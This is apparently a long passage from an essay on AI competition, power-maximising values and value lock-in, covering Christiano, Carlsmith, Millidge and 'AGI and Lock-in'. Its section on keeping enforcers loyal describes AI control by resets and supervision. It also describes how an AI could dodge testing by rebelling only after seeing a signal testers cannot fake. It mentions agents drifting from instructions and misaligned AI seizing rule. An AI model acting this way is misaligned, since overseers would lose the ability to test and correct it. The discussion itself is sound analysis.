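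Dai also argued that people make mistakes a perfect strategist would avoid, so an AI system that defers to its owner will do worse than one that doesn't. For instance, an owner who insists on understanding every plan cannot use a plan that is too complicated for her. Christiano answered that, instead of giving detailed orders, she could tell the system to gain influence on her behalf and make sure that she stays in control of it. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writings had described assistants with far narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment. Christiano replied that those writings described systems used during training, and that the finished assistant would act on what its owner would want on reflection. This makes the assistant more competitive, but the owner has to trust its judgement about what she would want.

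Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Copying a rival's strategy doesn't help people who have given away the resources they needed to carry it out.

Patience is just as useful to fanatics, as Crawford (2024) points out in *Should we expect the future to be good?*. He models a population in which 1 per cent are well-meaning people who plan for the long term, 0.2 per cent are fanatics who do the same, and everyone else thinks about the short term. The groups follow the selection rule from the previous section, with growth rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1. The fanatics overtake the well-meaning group after about five units of time. The well-meaning group's share still grows at the expense of the short-term thinkers and peaks at just over 20 per cent of the population after about eight units, when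 the fanatics already make up about half. After 20 units it is back to about 1 per cent.

Crawford accepts that fanatics are unlikely to keep such a lead permanently, and concludes only that nobody should be confident about who will win. His examples of fanatical beliefs that spread fast include Nazism and Maoism. But ruthlessness can backfire. Germany's conquests drove Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States into an alliance that destroyed the Nazi regime twelve years after Hitler took power.

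### When a strategy is not worth copying

Power-maximising values are the most serious threat to the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent with these values wants to grow and consume resources as ends in themselves, unlike a paperclip maximiser, which wants resources to make paperclips and so loses out when they are wasted. Carlsmith called such values locust-like, but later regretted the term because it makes their holders sound like pests.

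Suppose one of the two states at the oilfields cares only about how many fields it claims. A treaty that made both sides go slowly would give it 50 fields, the same number it gets when both hurry, so it has no reason to sign. The state that wants oil then has to hurry as well, and it ends up with 30 fields' worth of oil instead of the 50 it could have had under the treaty. It still holds as many fields as its rival.

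The result is different if hurrying burns 95 per cent of the oil. If the state that wants oil hurries, it claims 50 fields but has only 2.5 fields' worth of oil left. If it goes slowly, it claims 10 and keeps all of their oil. It therefore goes slowly, and its rival takes the other 90. It could still hurry as its rival does, but that would burn most of the oil it wanted. In this example, the state does better by going slowly whenever hurrying burns more than 80 per cent of the oil. Two states that both wanted oil would not race if hurrying burned that much, because even a state that hurried alone would get less oil than if it also went slowly.

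Good values are the greatest handicap when expanding quickly wastes a lot of resources but also gains a lot of territory. Whether both conditions hold in reality depends largely on how hard it is to settle space and defend the settlements. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, a peaceful civilisation would also have to put as many resources into weapons as a power-maximiser, which would willingly keep building them.

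Everyone else can still coordinate against power-maximisers, by agreeing not to create them or to stop them while they are weak. Carlsmith admits that the example is slightly rigged, since he is free to pick the one kind of rival that nobody can bargain with. There may be few or no such minds among those a civilisation might create. But ordinary competition pushes minds some way towards being like this. An emulated lawyer who comes to love winning for its own sake may win more cases than one who has to be persuaded that each case matters. Christiano sees something similar in present-day organisations, where those that value expansion for itself grow aggressively while others struggle to expand without compromising their values. Partial power-maximisers seem much more likely than pure ones, and could also be easier to bargain with because they still want something besides growth.

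### Scruples, dependants and other handicaps

A ruler who will not lie, torture or break treaties has fewer options than one who will. Crawford thinks fanatics are more likely to seize power ruthlessly and silence their opponents. Coordination helps a good deal, because even thieves do not want to be robbed, and a law that everyone enforces can remove most of the advantage of stealing. Scruples can also be an asset, since people prefer to lend to and ally with someone who keeps her word. Agents with bad values can have scruples too, as with a violent sect that refuses to charge interest. Either side could therefore have this handicap, although a good agent with firm moral rules still has reason to fear a bad one with none.

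Good values can be a handicap when the most efficient strategy causes the harm that good people want to prevent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives the example of simple programs inside larger AI systems that resemble the brain's pain mechanisms closely enough to suffer. Owners might use them everywhere because "profit and power may take precedence over pity". An altruist who copied this strategy would create the suffering she opposed, while a callous rival would lose nothing. But if the rival was only indifferent to suffering, the altruist could pay him to use painless programs instead. Suppose these cost 1 per cent more to run and each side controls half the economy. She could then cover his extra cost with 1 per cent of her own income, as long as she could check that he had switched.

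Tyranny might likewise be more effective than democracy. Liberal societies have competed well over the past century or so, but Carlsmith warns that this period covers only a small sample of possible political systems. The societies in that sample also all relied on human workers and soldiers, so their governments benefited from having those people's consent.

Those with good values may also have frail dependants. Biological people need air, food and mild weather, which machines do not. Supporting them need not take a large share of resources, since everyone could go on using energy at the present rate with one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output. But enemies could threaten them. A rival could demand territory in return for not poisoning the atmosphere, and a paperclip maximiser would not have this weakness. A treaty against attacking dependants would help if the rival also had something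 fragile to protect, such as a shrine or an original copy of its founder. Anyone who loves something fragile has this handicap, and that includes everyone who cares about humans.

Some minds might save resources by not caring what their successors value. One commenter on Christiano's 2013 post suggested that agents built to keep their values stable might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Error-correcting codes make exact copying easy, but checking a mind that keeps learning could take far more resources. A paperclip maximiser that wanted its successors to keep making paperclips would need the same checks, so the burden is the same for good and bad values. Those who wanted their values to last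 could share the work of developing better checks. Rivals that didn't check might win the competition without preserving their original values.

Some values may also be easier to persuade people of than others. Crawford thinks concern for everyone has a natural appeal in peaceful times, but that fanatical groups recruit better when people are frightened and want a simple message and somewhere to belong. Persuasion could therefore favour either side, and the advantage might shift during a crisis. Rival groups could agree not to manipulate each other's members, but they would often disagree about which arguments counted as manipulation.

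Careless developers may outgrow careful ones. Suppose careless developers grow by 12 per cent a year and careful ones by 10 per cent. If 1 per cent of the careless ones destroy themselves each year, the group still grows by 10.9 per cent and gains on the careful developers. If 3 per cent destroy themselves, it grows by only 8.6 per cent and falls behind. So careless developers fall behind if accidents are frequent enough and hurt only those who cause them. If a single accident could ruin everyone, careful developers would gain nothing from their care unless they could also restrain the others. An agreement to slow down would benefit all developers, but those who most need to sign it are the ones who see no danger. Competition that rewards haste could favour good or bad values, though it is more likely to put values that call for long reflection before acting at a disadvantage.

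### Whether competition could produce good values

All these handicaps rest on the assumption that goodness and success are different things. Millidge (2026) replies in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* that harsh competition produced human values in the first place. He credits it with affection and anger at cheats. He also credits it with curiosity and play, which lead animals to explore, and with envy, which he thinks helps to stop any one animal from becoming too powerful. Each human generation then refined the habits that held large groups together and taught them as ideas such as duty and justice.

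Millidge has less faith in slack, the freedom from competitive pressure that many people think allows art and kindness to exist. He thinks slack mostly produces drift, and that most random changes lead to results nobody would value.

Part of his argument depends on repeated dealings. Suppose two traders each earn 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while one who cheats an honest partner earns 5. If they will never meet again, each does better by cheating. Now suppose that after each deal there is a chance *d* that they will deal again, and that a trader who has been honest so far will cheat for ever once her partner cheats. Staying honest pays if

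*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1),

so they need at least a 50 per cent chance of meeting again. Minds with long lives and perfect memories could easily meet this condition. Millidge expects AI systems to cooperate better than people do, partly because they could share thoughts directly and inspect each other for signs of deceit.

The same formula shows why such cooperation might not extend to the weak. Suppose one trader is so powerful that she earns 2.9 even when her partner refuses to cooperate. The lower figure in the formula rises from 1 to 2.9, and she needs a 95 per cent chance of meeting her partner again before honesty is worthwhile. If she could earn more than 3 by taking what she wanted, honesty would never be worthwhile. Biological people, with little to offer and little power to retaliate, could be in the weaker trader's position.

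Millidge points out that an AI could be stronger than any other and still be weaker than all the others together. If most AI systems had values that overlapped with human ones, they would have good reason to unite against a paperclip maximiser. He also imagines minds merging into much larger ones. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh could not trust his generals, but an AI could send a copy of itself instead. Other minds would agree to join only if the merged mind offered them something. Its values might therefore have to appeal widely, as liberalism did by allowing people with different beliefs to work together, but here too people would need something to bargain with.

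In the discussion of the talk, one commenter distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People easily drop useful habits, as when someone switches to a better appointment calendar after five years with another kind. Friendliness that was only a useful habit would end as soon as betrayal became more useful. Human affection outlasts its usefulness because evolution built it into brains that people cannot edit. Digital minds might be able to edit themselves, and competition could favour those that did.

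Another commenter compared such minds to corporations, which make agreements and protect their reputations, although a world of only corporations would have nobody in it to care about. Millidge largely accepted these points. He said that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that future cooperation might exclude humans and rest on values we wouldn't consider good. Human history therefore shows that competition can produce kindness, but we can't infer from it how often this would happen among minds built differently.

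### What a world of power-maximisers might contain

Carlsmith thinks people may be too quick to assume that nothing of worth would be left if good values lost and minds that value only growth took over. These minds would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would keep learning, and their science might become far better than ours. They might also form a changing variety of types, as species do in an ecosystem, rather than endless copies of one design.

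The main reason for doubt is that two things that usually occur together can stop doing so once someone pursues only one of them. Pupils who know more history usually get better marks, but a school that cares only about marks can raise them by drilling pupils in past papers, without teaching much history. Similarly, curiosity and joy may accompany success in every animal we know, but a designer who wants only success can look for ways to get it without them.

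Competition would preserve a good thing only for as long as it was the most efficient way to gain power, as with rest among Hanson's emulations. Suppose minds learn best with ten hours of play a week. Under competition, they would end up with about ten hours, even if they would prefer thirty. If someone then invented a program that taught the same lessons in a minute, the ten hours would disappear.

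Consciousness might be more likely than play to survive competition. If any mind that models itself and the world well enough is conscious, no unconscious substitute could be more efficient, and a world of power-maximisers would be full of experience. But consciousness may be just the way brains happen to do the job, in which case unconscious programs might take over the work, as Bostrom feared. Carlsmith regards the question as open.

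Consciousness alone would not make these lives good. Pleasure might be part of getting what one wants, but Carlsmith finds this harder to believe than the case for consciousness. Christiano finds it implausible that productive minds must be happy, and worries about a future full of minds that long to survive but feel no joy. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that space settlement by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevented. This is a personal judgement that does not count happiness, but it applies even to a future under human control, where at least some of those in charge would care about suffering.

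Beauty and love have weaker links to power. Competition shaped the gazelle, which is beautiful, but it also shapes missiles and factories, which fewer people admire. Power-maximisers would probably cooperate when it benefited them, but they would still fight wars and would have little reason to be gentle with anyone who could not help or harm them.

Carlsmith suggests that such a future might resemble wild nature, which some people love and others find horrifying because so many animals starve or are eaten. He thinks it could be all right, but he considers the chance of something very bad too high to accept without trying to prevent it. In his view, the best futures would require some limits on competition from power-maximisers, despite the dangers of giving anyone enough control to impose them.

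## How values could be held fixed for very long periods

Any limit on power-maximisers would have to outlast the minds that agreed to it. Suppose the founders of a world government want to permanently ban deleting a mind without its consent. They would have to record what the rule means, keep the record intact, build enforcers that keep wanting to apply it, and protect all of this from accidents and enemies. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would eventually make each of these steps possible for almost any rule. The physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote the paper, had already reviewed the arguments for and against in *Value lock-in notes* (2021).

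### Storing values in minds

The founders could write down a rule against deleting minds. Writing preserves a good deal, which is why the people who wrote the Bible influence the present more than people who lived before writing. But nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think about gene editing. The written rule would have similar gaps. It might not settle whether pausing a mind for ever counts as deletion, or whether a mind can consent to deletion on behalf of a copy it made an hour ago.

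Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the values in whole minds, which later generations could question in as much detail as they liked. If emulation works, the founders could store copies of themselves. If it doesn't, they could train an AI system, discuss many borderline cases with it, and leave it enough data about themselves to estimate what they would have thought about new cases. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution means.

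A designed system might preserve values better than a copy of a founder. People want things for themselves as well as for the world, so two copies of one founder might come into conflict over which of them should be happy or in charge. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the values they are meant to preserve. A few values, such as the belief that no generation should bind the next, could not be preserved this way at all.

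### Keeping the record intact

Computer memory occasionally flips a 1 to a 0, usually because of stray radiation. The simplest protection is to store every bit several times, compare the copies regularly, and overwrite any copy that disagrees with the majority.

Suppose a stored mind takes up a petabyte, or 8 million billion bits, and each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which is about right for ordinary memory. If three copies of each bit were compared daily and reset to the majority value, about two million errors would go uncorrected in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one uncorrected error in that time would be about 1 in 10,000.

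This protects against small, independent errors, but an earthquake could destroy all five copies at once. The founders would therefore keep complete sets in different parts of the world. If each of five sites has a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction on any day, and someone replaces a lost set within a day, the chance of losing all five together at some point in a billion years is about 0.04 per cent. Five copies of every bit at five sites take up 25 times as much storage as a single copy. That would be a heavy burden if it applied to all of a civilisation's data, but it costs very little for a few important minds. (It also requires a working civilisation to supply the electricity and replace worn-out machines.)

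Errors can occur while a mind is thinking as well as while it is in storage. To guard against them, engineers can split a computation into steps, run each step on several machines, and pass the most common answer to the next step. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that the number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a billion steps to a billion billion would only double the number of machines needed per step.

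### Keeping the enforcers loyal

Even if the record of the founders' values stays intact, someone has to enforce them. The enforcers have to learn about new weapons, new laws and new kinds of mind, and what they learn might change what they care about. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, the founders could protect that file and let everything else change. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and AI systems' values may be too. In some experiments, present-day AI agents already drift from their instructions.

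The founders would also have to give the enforcers the right goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that locking in values requires only a fairly easy version of the task. The enforcers need only about human-level ability. A dominant government could ban competing systems and so use methods too slow and expensive for a firm in a free market. The enforcers' values need not match the founders' perfectly either, since a system that stops every flagrant deletion would do most of what the founders wanted. If even this version proved too hard, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world, rather than people carrying on as before.

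The main protection against later drift is to reset the enforcers often. An enforcer that patrols a data centre, for example, could restart from its original state every morning. In the random-walk model, a chain of a thousand successors, each starting where the last one stopped, typically ends up about 32 steps from the founders. If every successor starts from the original instead, each typically stays within one step of it.

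Resets don't suit work that takes long experience, such as research on a new kind of computer. The government could instead have less experienced copies supervise the researcher and approve each design before anyone builds it. These copies would see too little of the research to judge every decision, but they could block anything catastrophic. For an important ruling, the government could also wake several copies of the original mind, tell them the facts in different orders, and let them argue. Other enforcers would only need to want to follow this central process's decisions, and to ask when they were unsure. Testing for that is easier than testing for a full understanding of the founders' values, although it makes the central process a single point of failure.

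The government could test enforcers by placing them in simulated crises. If the testers are at least as capable as the enforcer, they should notice any clue that gives the simulation away. But an enforcer could plan to rebel only after seeing something the testers cannot fake, such as the two prime factors of a particular enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. The government could supervise enforcers closely whenever such a signal appeared. Better still, if engineers could read an AI system's internal computations, they might spot the plan, or make the system believe it was not in a test and watch what it did.

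Some arguments might reliably turn loyal enforcers against the rule. A cautious government could train simple programs to recognise such arguments and keep them away from everyone else. It could also ban philosophy, or halt all technological progress so that no new questions arose. These measures would make values very stable, but a civilisation that stopped inventing too early could not leave Earth before the Sun destroyed it.

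*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that repeatedly resetting and interrogating human minds would be gravely wrong, and that doing this to AI systems might be wrong too. The founders' rule would raise this problem from the first reset, because an enforcer returned to its original state loses everything it experienced the day before. Someone would have to decide whether that counts as deleting a mind.

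### What voting can and cannot do

Resets leave some mistakes, and voting can remove many of those. If each copy errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three errs with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If three copies each err 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the majority errs about 0.03 per cent of the time. The middle column below gives the majority's error rate for larger groups. The last column assumes that each copy still errs 1 per cent of the time overall, but that in 0.1 per cent of cases a shared flaw makes all the copies err together.

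| Copies voting | Majority errs, all errors independent | Majority errs, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 0.03 per cent | 0.124 per cent |
| 5 | 0.001 per cent | 0.101 per cent |
| 9 | 0.000001 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Each extra pair of voters makes the majority far more reliable when their errors are independent, but a shared flaw keeps the error rate at 0.1 per cent or higher, even with a million voters.

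For values to have an even chance of staying fixed for *T* years, the yearly risk of failure must be about 0.69/*T*. For a million calendar years, that is about 7 in 10 million per calendar year. If the enforcers run at 1,000 times human speed, the risk per subjective year must be 1,000 times lower, or about 7 in 10 billion.

Suppose the enforcers make one decision each subjective year that would end the rule if they got it wrong. If their errors are independent, a panel of eleven is enough to give the rule an even chance of lasting a million calendar years. If they share the flaw, the rule has less than an even chance of lasting more than about 700 subjective years, or a little over eight calendar months, however large the panel is.

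A later panel could reverse most mistakes, but one with the same flaw as the original panel would probably uphold them. The founders could make shared flaws less likely by using several kinds of mind, built by different teams with different methods. But each new kind might understand the rule slightly differently, so the founders would have to balance the risk of a shared mistake against the risk of disagreement.

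The founders also could not confirm that the risk was low enough by waiting. To be 95 per cent confident that the yearly risk of failure is below 7 in 10 million, they would have to watch for about four million years without seeing a failure. They would instead have to rely on understanding how the enforcers work, and on simulations that might contain the same mistakes as the enforcers.

### Why old causes of change might lapse

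No past regime has come close to holding its values fixed for the very long periods considered here. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that these failures are weak evidence about what is possible, because past regimes fell for reasons that AGI could remove.

Outsiders have destroyed many regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also destabilise a society without invading it. Japan had given up guns almost entirely until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would face no outside threats unless it encountered aliens.

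Rulers also died. The pharaoh Akhenaten banned the worship of every Egyptian god except the sun disc, and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand for ever. After his death the old religion gradually returned and people pulled down many of the monuments. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, gives the more recent example of North Korea, which has tried hard to preserve its ideology but has still changed somewhat with each new leader's personality, health and competence. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had copied his own mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

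New technology used to shift power from one group to another. A coalition that already controlled nearly all the AI systems could use new inventions just as well as its enemies could, and *AGI and Lock-in* considers it implausible that any invention would favour a weak faction's values enough to reverse such a lead. An invention could still make the coalition's own aims conflict. For example, its founders might have wanted it to keep power, obey the public and leave people free to think for themselves. If a new medium then led the public to want a different government, the coalition would have to give up one of these aims.

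Regimes have also depended on people who could refuse to serve them. Soldiers can join a revolt, and a king may need a religion that persuades them he deserves their loyalty. AI soldiers could have the regime's survival as their own goal. Without help from inside, rebels would have to defeat the regime by force, which would be hopeless if the regime were much more powerful than they were.

Natural disasters seem easier to deal with. An asteroid or a large volcano could threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight for several years, and machines could keep running through that on nuclear power. Loyal AI systems could outnumber human enemies so heavily that watching every enemy would take only a small share of the economy. The government might get by with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a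 rival army or leaving for unsettled parts of space. Computer security seems the least certain, because a single hack might bring down a centralised world where it would only damage part of a divided one.

All of this assumes a government that is already dominant, and how anyone would get that much power is a separate question. It also treats the causes of instability one at a time. A real government could face a disaster, a hack and a disputed ruling in the same week, and each could make the others harder to handle.

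### Other ways for values to persist

Values might persist without a world government. MacAskill suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police systems to obey it. Each would have to let the other inspect those systems, and the inspections would require much better tools for reading an AI's goals than anyone has now. Both might gladly sign, because the treaty would spare them a war.

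People could also choose the values of those who come after them. Most future minds will probably be AI systems that somebody designed, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks a dictator with this power would not need to spy on his subjects, since he could have them designed to love him. Even without a dictator, letting the old choose what the young believe could end a common source of moral change, the replacement of older people by younger ones with different views. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely in this way, as old scientists die and younger ones with better views take their place.

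Adults might edit themselves as well. A believer could make his faith immune to all evidence, and his friends might press each other to do the same to prove their loyalty. Some edits would remove the wish to reverse them. For example, someone who gave himself a desire to obey a certain teacher, and a desire to keep that desire, would not want to undo either. This would matter most if such people also lived for ever and held power.

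Superintelligent advisers could warn rulers against plans that would lose them their power. And if defenders have a strong advantage in space, whoever settles a star system first might keep it indefinitely.

MacAskill summarises these mechanisms in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, and a reader there makes the simpler argument that values will change more slowly once technology, the economy and the population change more slowly. That seems right but incomplete, because values can also drift through experience and imitation, without new inventions.

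### From ten years to for ever

A government could build the whole system gradually. It might begin with enough control to last a decade, then use that decade to secure its rule for two more. MacAskill calls the point at which a regime can keep extending its rule in this way "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of lasting its first ten years, a 95 per cent chance of lasting the next twenty and a 97.5 per cent chance of lasting the forty after that, with each later period twice as long and half as risky as the one before. Its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent per period, the regime would have only a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, and its chance of survival would keep falling towards zero. Long-run survival therefore depends mostly on whether the regime learns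 to protect itself faster than new dangers appear.

The rulers could also put off deciding what to fix. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a case in which people first make society safe from sudden collapse, then think about their values for hundreds of years and slowly become surer of them. Lock-in might then never happen on a particular day. MacAskill thinks something like this could already be under way. The American constitution gave certain liberal values 250 years of influence, and if the United States led the world into superintelligence and built those values into its AI systems, they might have influence for millions of years more.

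In 2025, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in AI progress driven by AI itself) starting within ten years at more than one in three. He also cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He considers it "reasonably likely" that events in present lifetimes will have effects that persist in this way. His estimate that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century partly summarises these judgements. None of them measures how often a regime that tried to fix its values would succeed.

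### Possible, and likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI systems can be given the right goals and kept to them. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could stop changing altogether if it had to. Lasting billions or trillions of years would mean leaving Earth and perhaps meeting aliens, and would depend on a universe that people have studied for only a few centuries. Setting aliens aside, the authors think trillion-year stability is more likely than not to be feasible, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well supported.

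These estimates cover only feasibility, and the paper acknowledges that hardly anyone may want an institution they could not alter if they changed their minds.

Many groups would want to make at least one thing permanent. A dictator might want his regime to last, while libertarians might want a permanent ban on interfering with people's freedom. Others might want to guarantee free debate forever and leave every other decision to future people. A great many would agree to a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. A very rich society could also maintain stability with a smaller share of its income, and rival groups could build AI systems to enforce compromises they wouldn't trust each other to keep.

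Someone who cared only about the near future might still accept a small risk of drift. A government could, for instance, use its spare storage for something more enjoyable instead of using it to prevent drift.

### Whether immortal systems decay

Hanson (2022) objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that living for ever does not mean staying the same. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software need never die, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate part of the mind that learning cannot affect. He adds that immortality would not put anyone in charge. For example, bacteria compete fiercely, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal.

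One of Hanson's readers adds that firms seem to age much as bodies do. Founders leave, a firm's secrets get lost or watered down, and bureaucracy builds up.

Much of this decay comes from replacing people and altering code. An untouched copy of a program from 1995 has not changed. It seems to have rotted because the machines and other programs around it have changed, and it will usually run again on a simulation of an old machine. Similarly, a firm that could regularly restore its founder with all her knowledge would not lose its secrets when she retired. The proposal in *AGI and Lock-in* also does not require values to be stored separately, since resets would work on a mind whose values were mixed in with everything else.

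The objection is stronger against a whole institution than against a stored mind. The founders' copies would stay the same while the world changed, and every year it would take longer to explain the world to them. Someone would have to update the tests, simulations and summaries, and could introduce their own changes in doing so. To prevent this decay completely, the institution might have to stop the world around it from changing too.

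Formation Research accepts the argument about error correction and suggests deliberately building decay into AI systems so that a bad lock-in does not last. Developers could randomly change a system's internal numbers while it runs, give it a fixed lifespan, or make it restart at regular intervals so that others have a chance to take back control. Random changes would also make the system worse at useful tasks, and a system that can rewrite itself could remove any of these limits. Restarts are also the main way to keep values fixed, so they would weaken a regime only if it lost control while the system was off.

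### Shared mistakes and new questions

A civilisation could keep its goal unchanged and still pursue the wrong thing. Suppose its fixed goal is to produce as much happiness as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same energy. The argument rests on a mistake that all of the civilisation's systems are prone to make, so reset copies also find it convincing and the systems vote unanimously to act on it. The civilisation then fills its territory with the new minds, which in fact feel nothing.

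It could try to avoid this by locking in a particular design of happy mind instead of happiness in general. But it would then be stuck with its first attempt, which might be based on a mistake.

Those who think lock-in is feasible can reply that a careful civilisation would have many different minds check each argument under varied conditions. To take no chances, it could give nearly all its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics. However, engineering keeps raising philosophical questions. Before moving everyone to a new kind of chip, for example, somebody has to decide whether minds would still be conscious on it. A civilisation that refused to consider such questions would also have to forgo the technology. If doing so lost 99 per cent of the future's potential value, it would hardly matter that lock-in was technically possible.

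Even perfect reasoners may face questions that the original values do not settle. Suppose two minds merge and the result remembers both lives. The founders banned deletion without consent, but they never considered whether a merger deletes anyone. Copies of the founders might approve of the merger if it were described as a marriage and object if it were described as two deaths. If their answer depends on the description, there may be no correct answer for them to find by voting.

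A central court could settle disputed questions for everyone, which would prevent conflict between enforcers. Using fresh copies of the founders as judges in each case would stop the court from drifting through its own precedents. But its rulings would still change the society that brings the next case. Once the judges allow minds to merge, for example, merged minds can own property and bring cases of their own, raising questions that depend on the earlier ruling. After enough of these rulings, a society might still forbid deletion in words its founders would recognise, even though its way of life had become unfamiliar to them.

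A broad value is much harder to preserve than a narrow rule because it needs more reinterpretation as the world changes. "Respect every mind" will need a new interpretation for each new kind of mind, whereas a ban on building a certain bomb may need hardly any. A value can also be locked in only roughly. If the founders' rule reliably prevented mass deletion but left mergers to chance, the long-run future would still be much less uncertain than before.

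### Whether honest thought would end in one place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that institutions that think hard about what is right might all reach much the same answer, for instance if there are moral facts that any sufficiently careful thinker would discover. In that case, an institution could keep a mistaken value only by refusing to think about it, and their claim that many different values can be fixed would apply only to institutions that avoided some parts of philosophy.

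Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, argues that such broad agreement is unlikely. If there are no moral facts, the values that humans share seem too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed conclusions. If there are, people might learn them and still not care enough to act on them, or might never have the peace and freedom to work them out.

The series also questions the popular view that, after enough thought, humans would agree with each other but AI systems and aliens would not agree with them. Forethought thinks it more likely that either nearly everyone would agree or hardly anyone would. If the best outcome is a very narrow target, shared human feelings give too little guidance for different people to reach it. They would need outside guidance, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and those arguments should persuade other kinds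 of mind too.

If nearly everyone would agree on values after enough thought, the danger comes from institutions that stop thinking early, since any that continue will reach the same values. If hardly anyone would agree, even patient and open-minded institutions could settle on very different values, and it would matter a great deal which of them had power. An institution cannot tell in advance which of these is true. It can allow for the first possibility by fixing only its protections for open debate, but if arguments can corrupt its enforcers, those protections are also the least stable thing it could fix.

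### Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky argues in his "most important century" essays that AI could make this century the most important in human history, but he considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning.

He still thinks it plausible that advanced technology could remove most of the causes of change in societies. He lists death, disaster and governments' inability to see or control most of what goes on among these causes. Whoever ran the computers that housed a digital society could see everything, and could program the society to return to an earlier state whenever something important changed. Societies have also changed because elected governments wanted to keep improving people's lives. Once little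 was left to improve, voters might prefer to keep things as they were.

Competition between societies is the source of change on Karnofsky's list that technology seems least likely to remove, since governments with complete control at home could still attack each other. He suggests that this competition might end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Otherwise, he thinks the future might still be predictable in an important way, because competition would fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive minds. The future might then stay truly open only if people took deliberate steps to prevent both lock-in and unlimited competition.

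Even if lock-in never happens and the future stays unpredictable for billions of years, this could still be the last century in which humans can shape the handover to whatever comes after them. But whether competition continues matters a great deal to anyone who wants to keep particular values, because a government that has solved every problem of storage, testing and loyalty could still lose a war.

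## Who could restrain competition, and at what cost

Competition can override what people want in less obvious ways than war. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, yet farming spread over nearly the whole world. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. The losers moved away, died or took up farming. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Guive Assadi answers in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

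Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition produces an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The term excludes compromises that leave every party a little disappointed, and competition that people set up on purpose, such as an election.

People today may underrate this possibility because rich countries can make many harmful choices and still do well. Many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suggests that technology has been changing too fast for competition to weed out the practices that do badly at each stage. If invention slows, competition will have time to do so. With fast minds, this would take fewer calendar years, since at 1,000 times human speed a technology that lasted ten calendar years would be in use for 10,000 subjective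 years.

### Three ways out

Assadi finds three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Separate states could do the same by agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. He finds it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these, which gives a lower limit on its probability:

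P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each of these at 50 per cent should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get the product down to 1 per cent with three equal factors, each would have to be about 21.5 per cent. That means being almost 80 per cent confident in each remedy, even after the others have failed. (The formula leaves out extinction and seizure of power by AI systems. If those have a 20 per cent chance between them, 12.5 per cent becomes 10.)

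It is only a lower limit because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. But it also assumes that unrestrained competition always prevails, which is doubtful if good values are only a small handicap. Minds that grow 10 per cent more slowly than their rivals could still hold nearly all of the solar system's resources when there was no room left to grow.

### Governing minds a thousand times faster

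No government has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers. Existing international bodies mostly cannot force countries to comply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it cannot make the country stop.

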